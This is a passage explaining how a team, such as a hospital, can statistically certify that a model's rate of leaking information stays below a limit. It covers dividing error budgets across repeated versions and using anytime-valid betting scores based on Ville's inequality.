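To limit the chance of ever issuing a false certificate to δ, the team can divide δ among all the tests in the series. For example, it can test version j at the level δ/(j(j + 1)). These levels never add up to more than δ, however many versions there are. With δ at 5%, a 1% limit requires 368 clean answers for the first version, 766 for the tenth and 1,216 for the hundredth, so this approach is practical even with frequent updates.

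A hospital needs such a budget if it keeps modifying a failed model until some version passes, because each test gives an inadequate version another chance to pass by luck. If it tests each version once and claims only 95% confidence for that test, the number of earlier versions doesn't matter.

Looking at the data repeatedly causes the same problem within a single test. A team that checks after every hundred answers and stops as soon as the exact test passes has many chances to pass by luck. An anytime-valid test lets the team check whenever it likes. In one simple version, the team starts with a score of 1. To test a 1% limit for a model that it expects to leak about 0.2% of the time, it multiplies the score by 0.998/0.99 for each clean answer and by 0.2 for each leak. If the true rate is 1% or more, the score doesn't rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1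 in 20, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The team can therefore certify the model with 95% confidence as soon as the score reaches 20.

This takes 373 clean answers, compared with 299 for a fixed-size test, and each leak means about 200 more are needed. The hospital's eight leaks in 2,000 answers would give a score of 23.5, so its claim would still hold even if the team had checked after every answer.

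*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) applies the same principle to thresholds that a team keeps adjusting as calibration data arrive. It also covers a shifted population, but only if the team already has the correct weights. A team can keep the questions up to date by drawing the test answers from live use. But if the kinds of question change during the test, a passing score of 20 is evidence only that the leakage rate was below 1% at some point, not that it is below 1% now. After any change to the model, the team has to restart the score from 1.
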